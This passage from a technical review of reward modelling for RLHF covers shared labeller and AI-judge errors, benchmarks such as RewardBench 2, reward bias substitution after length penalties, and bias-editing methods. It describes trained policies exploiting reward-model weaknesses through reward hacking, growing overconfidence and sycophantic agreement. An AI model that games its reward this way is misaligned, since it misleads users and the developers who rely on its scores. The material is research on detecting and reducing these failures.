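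Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about labellers who work under the same stressful conditions, and add that a held-out test has the same blind spot if its labels come from the same workforce. They suggest looking for indirect traces, such as choices that drift over a working session or shift for many labellers at once after their instructions change. These traces could reveal a bias that comes and goes, but a constant bias, such as a preference for confident answers, would leave none.

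AI judges can share mistakes too. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Since every answer was yes or no, these figures imply that both models contradicted the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries. Their agreement doesn't show whether the human labels or the models were wrong.

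### Tests with known answers

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the two kinds of accuracy separately. One part of its benchmark has 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 questions from mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tests, each with 32 answers marked right or wrong by a program or answer key.

They also checked the benchmark against trained policies. Nine reward models each picked preferred answers from the same pool of 128,000, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes. The starting model had a rating of 1178 on the same scale:

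| Reward model | Agreement with votes (hard prompts) | Accuracy on known answers | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 8 billion parameters | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| Athene, 70 billion | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| Baseline that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% | not tested |

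The baseline predicted votes about as well as a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so a developer who checked only how well they predicted votes could not have told them apart. But the baseline did worse than chance at finding correct answers.

The larger Athene model was better on both measures. The larger InternLM2 model was better on known answers, slightly worse at predicting votes, and trained a policy that voters liked less. Neither pair shows the feared pattern, in which the larger model is better at predicting people's preferences but worse at identifying correct answers. However, these reward models were trained on other data, so their agreement with Arena votes does not directly measure how well they predict their own labellers' preferences.

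A reward model's accuracy on the votes was the best single predictor of a policy's rating, which is unsurprising because votes also decide the rating. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, vote-based measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the rating better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

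The benchmark can't show whether a reward model agrees with human voters when they are wrong, because the human votes and the known answers belong to different questions.

#### RewardBench 2 and later benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For nearly all prompts, the model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

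Some subjects have more reliable correctness labels than others. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks the text. For mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer and verified every case by hand. For factual accuracy, which supplies a quarter of the prompts, two language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept it if both agreed, with spot checks. Gehrmann's result is a reason to trust the factual accuracy labels less than the others.

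Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks. The score was much less closely related to the quality of policies trained with reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring ones produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the top-scoring models produced worse policies because they had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

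Later benchmarks are more specialised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists benchmarks for long documents and individual users' preferences, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted policy results better than two rival tests, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

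A good general score is also a poor guide to particular biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on the original RewardBench with their behaviour on social questions. Higher-scoring models were more accurate on questions of safety and ethics (a correlation of 0.80) and avoided racial stereotypes more often (0.56). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could easily be chance with only 24 models, but there was no sign that higher-scoring models did better.

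Their work also shows that the score on a known-answer test can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a 70-billion-parameter reward model ranked the acceptable action higher only 39.4% of the time. This rose to 99.6% when the prompt stated what kind of action was wanted. Developers should try several wordings before they blame a low score on the labels.

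### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds a bias may try to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a penalty on length. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy where they started.

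After the length correction, the policy can no longer gain reward by writing more, so it gains reward through some other feature that the reward model overvalues. This is called reward bias substitution. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, so brevity may have caused some of the lost accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have called the correction a success.

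#### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

A proof shows that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true value of every test answer is known.

The idea of the proof is to keep the test fixed and change only the starting policy. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and quality, all scaled to have variance 1. Only quality matters, but the reward model scores

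length + confidence + quality

and the correction removes length from the sum. Suppose the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution. Under the usual KL penalty, removing length then changes the trained policy's average quality by

−(correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's answers) / β

The same formula gives the change in confidence, with the correlation between length and confidence in its place. With β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

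| Length and quality | Length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more overconfident |
| +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | Bias substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same test answers, the same true values and the same two versions of the reward model, so any accuracy, correlation or win rate calculated from them is also the same. The outcome depends on how features go together in the policy's own writing, which the test set contains no information about.

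In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when the correction removes length. The paper's definition of substitution counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a welcome one. The table reverses the sign to match the experiment, but this reversal doesn't affect the argument.

The theorem applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, and exploitation often involves such answers.

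#### Testing on the policy's own answers

A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then measuring how true quality and every other unwanted feature differ between the two policies' answers. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The method is hard to apply in practice because someone has to judge true quality on new answers and think of the right features to track, and a bias that nobody measures can still grow.

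Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all the evidence needed to show that it worked.

They also retested the length calibration that had raised RewardBench scores by about three points. Across all answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration. In one case, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

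### Where to spend

The remedies differ in which error they act on:

| Remedy | Estimation error | Systematic labelling error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Usually falls | Reward model may copy more or less of it |
| More labels of the same kind | Falls | Stays in the labels and becomes easier to learn |
| Better-informed labellers | Little change, or a rise if the reward model lacks their information | Falls where ignorance or haste caused it |
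| Checkable rewards | Removed for whatever the check covers | Removed if the check is right |
| Targeted bias correction | Can fall | Can fall, but other biases may grow |
| Weaker optimisation | Same error, less exploitation | Same error, less exploitation |

**Capacity.** The best 8-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 averaged 72.8 on their benchmark, and the best 70-billion-parameter one averaged 76.1. Factual accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.3% and mathematics from 61.7% to 69.9%. The score for following precise instructions fell from 44.4% to 41.9%, but with 160 prompts a difference that small could be chance. These tests have known answers, so the net effect of size on the target was good, whatever happened to the errors copied from labellers. Using a larger model makes sense if *a*, the rate at which it agrees with mistaken labellers, stays flat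 or falls as size grows.

Adding more of the same labels brings very quickly diminishing returns even when every label is correct, as the gold-model experiments showed. If the labels are biased, a larger set also makes the bias easier to learn. The confidence loss can reduce how much the reward model copies this bias, but only where the model's own answers are right.

**Giving labellers better information** addresses the cause of labelling errors, but the evidence for it is patchy. Evaluators who had three minutes per answer would presumably have avoided many of their mistakes with more time. The reward model must also receive the labellers' extra information, or it won't be able to distinguish their better judgements from arbitrary ones, as happened when reward models scored arguments about a passage they were never given.

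Experts also disagree systematically. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same scoring guide. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible schools of thought. Averaging more expert labels would not remove these differences, so a developer has to decide which school defines a good answer.

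AI assistance can be cheap and may help a lot. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the developer Skywork scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2. Its successor, with the same size and model family, scored 84.1 after training on data from people and AI systems working together. That 11-point gain is more than three times what Malik and colleagues got from almost nine times as many parameters. But Skywork also scaled up its data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assistance. AI critiques, which point out flaws to labellers, should help most when the labellers can verify them. If the critic shares the policy's blind spots, it won't point out the worst mistakes.

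**Checkable rewards.** Where a program can decide whether an answer is right, a learned reward model is often a poor choice. The highest-scoring reward model in Malik and colleagues' published results was right on only 66.3% of the precise-instruction questions, which a short program can check. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines such checks with an ordinary reward model's score, so less of the reward depends on the learned model. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that rules are hard to write when many different answers are correct, as with proofs. A faulty check is also a systematic error, and the arithmetic experiments with planted keywords showed that a policy can find such errors quickly.

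**Weaker optimisation** leaves the reward model unchanged and limits the damage from both kinds of error, but the policy also learns less of what the labellers got right. In the experiment with AI judges that emphasised values such as supportiveness, the effect on inappropriate agreement was ten times as large after 1,000 training steps as after 10. Matching the KL budget to the amount of data, as the scaling results suggest, doesn't protect against labelling error, because that rule assumes correct labels.

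#### Editing a bias out of the reward model

Targeted correction has the most detailed recent results. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit a finished reward model without retraining it. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of numbers describing the answer, h, by a list of weights, v. For each feature, such as length, confidence or flattery, the method finds the direction C in which h moves as the feature increases, and removes part of the weights along it:

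new v = v − λ × (v·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering label accuracy by more than a fixed amount. For a new set of answers, the method then picks the features that most affect their scores, without needing labels.

Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8% and from 67.0% to 73.9% on three tests in which superficial features can mislead. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with the original and edited versions of one reward model. The policy's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original and to 285 with the edited version. An AI judge rated the answers of the policy trained with the edited version slightly higher in quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and less sycophantic. A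 second policy also became less wordy and less sycophantic, with no change in quality.

The limit on lost label accuracy protects preferences that labellers have good reason to hold. It also restricts how much of a shared mistake the method can remove, because a reward model that stops copying its labellers' mistakes predicts their labels less accurately. The method is therefore better suited to biases the reward model has exaggerated than to those it has copied faithfully. The main policy tests measured wordiness and sycophancy but not confidence, which grew in the length-penalty experiment. The method's effect on confidence still needs to be checked, as does that of an agreement penalty, which subtracts a known bias in much the same way.

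### A deliberately coarse reward model

If a finer reward model may copy more mistakes, a developer could choose a small one or stop training early. Some evidence supports this. The coarse model did better in the first Gaussian example, and stopping at the right moment helped in the weak-to-strong experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. This fits the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, where a reward model that scored 50 did about as well under reinforcement learning as one that scored 68. A small reward model also takes less compute to run.

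The plateau is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers reported each policy at its best point during training, which would hide a later collapse. A policy trained with a coarse reward model may reach the same peak but get worse sooner, as happened with small reward models in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The plateau did not appear with best-of-N, where better reward models kept giving better results.

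The main objection to using a coarse reward model is that developers can't choose what it fails to learn. It may have a stronger obvious bias, such as a preference for length, and less of the subtle judgement that would offset it, as the forum-trained reward models did early in training. Early stopping has a similar problem, because developers need known answers to find the right moment to stop. If they have those answers, they can instead use them to correct the labels or remove a specific bias, and keep the larger model's better judgement of everything else.

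A coarse reward model is still worth including in the comparison. If policies trained on it under equal optimisation pressure give better answers by a measure independent of the labellers, the developer should use it and suspect that the labels are flawed.
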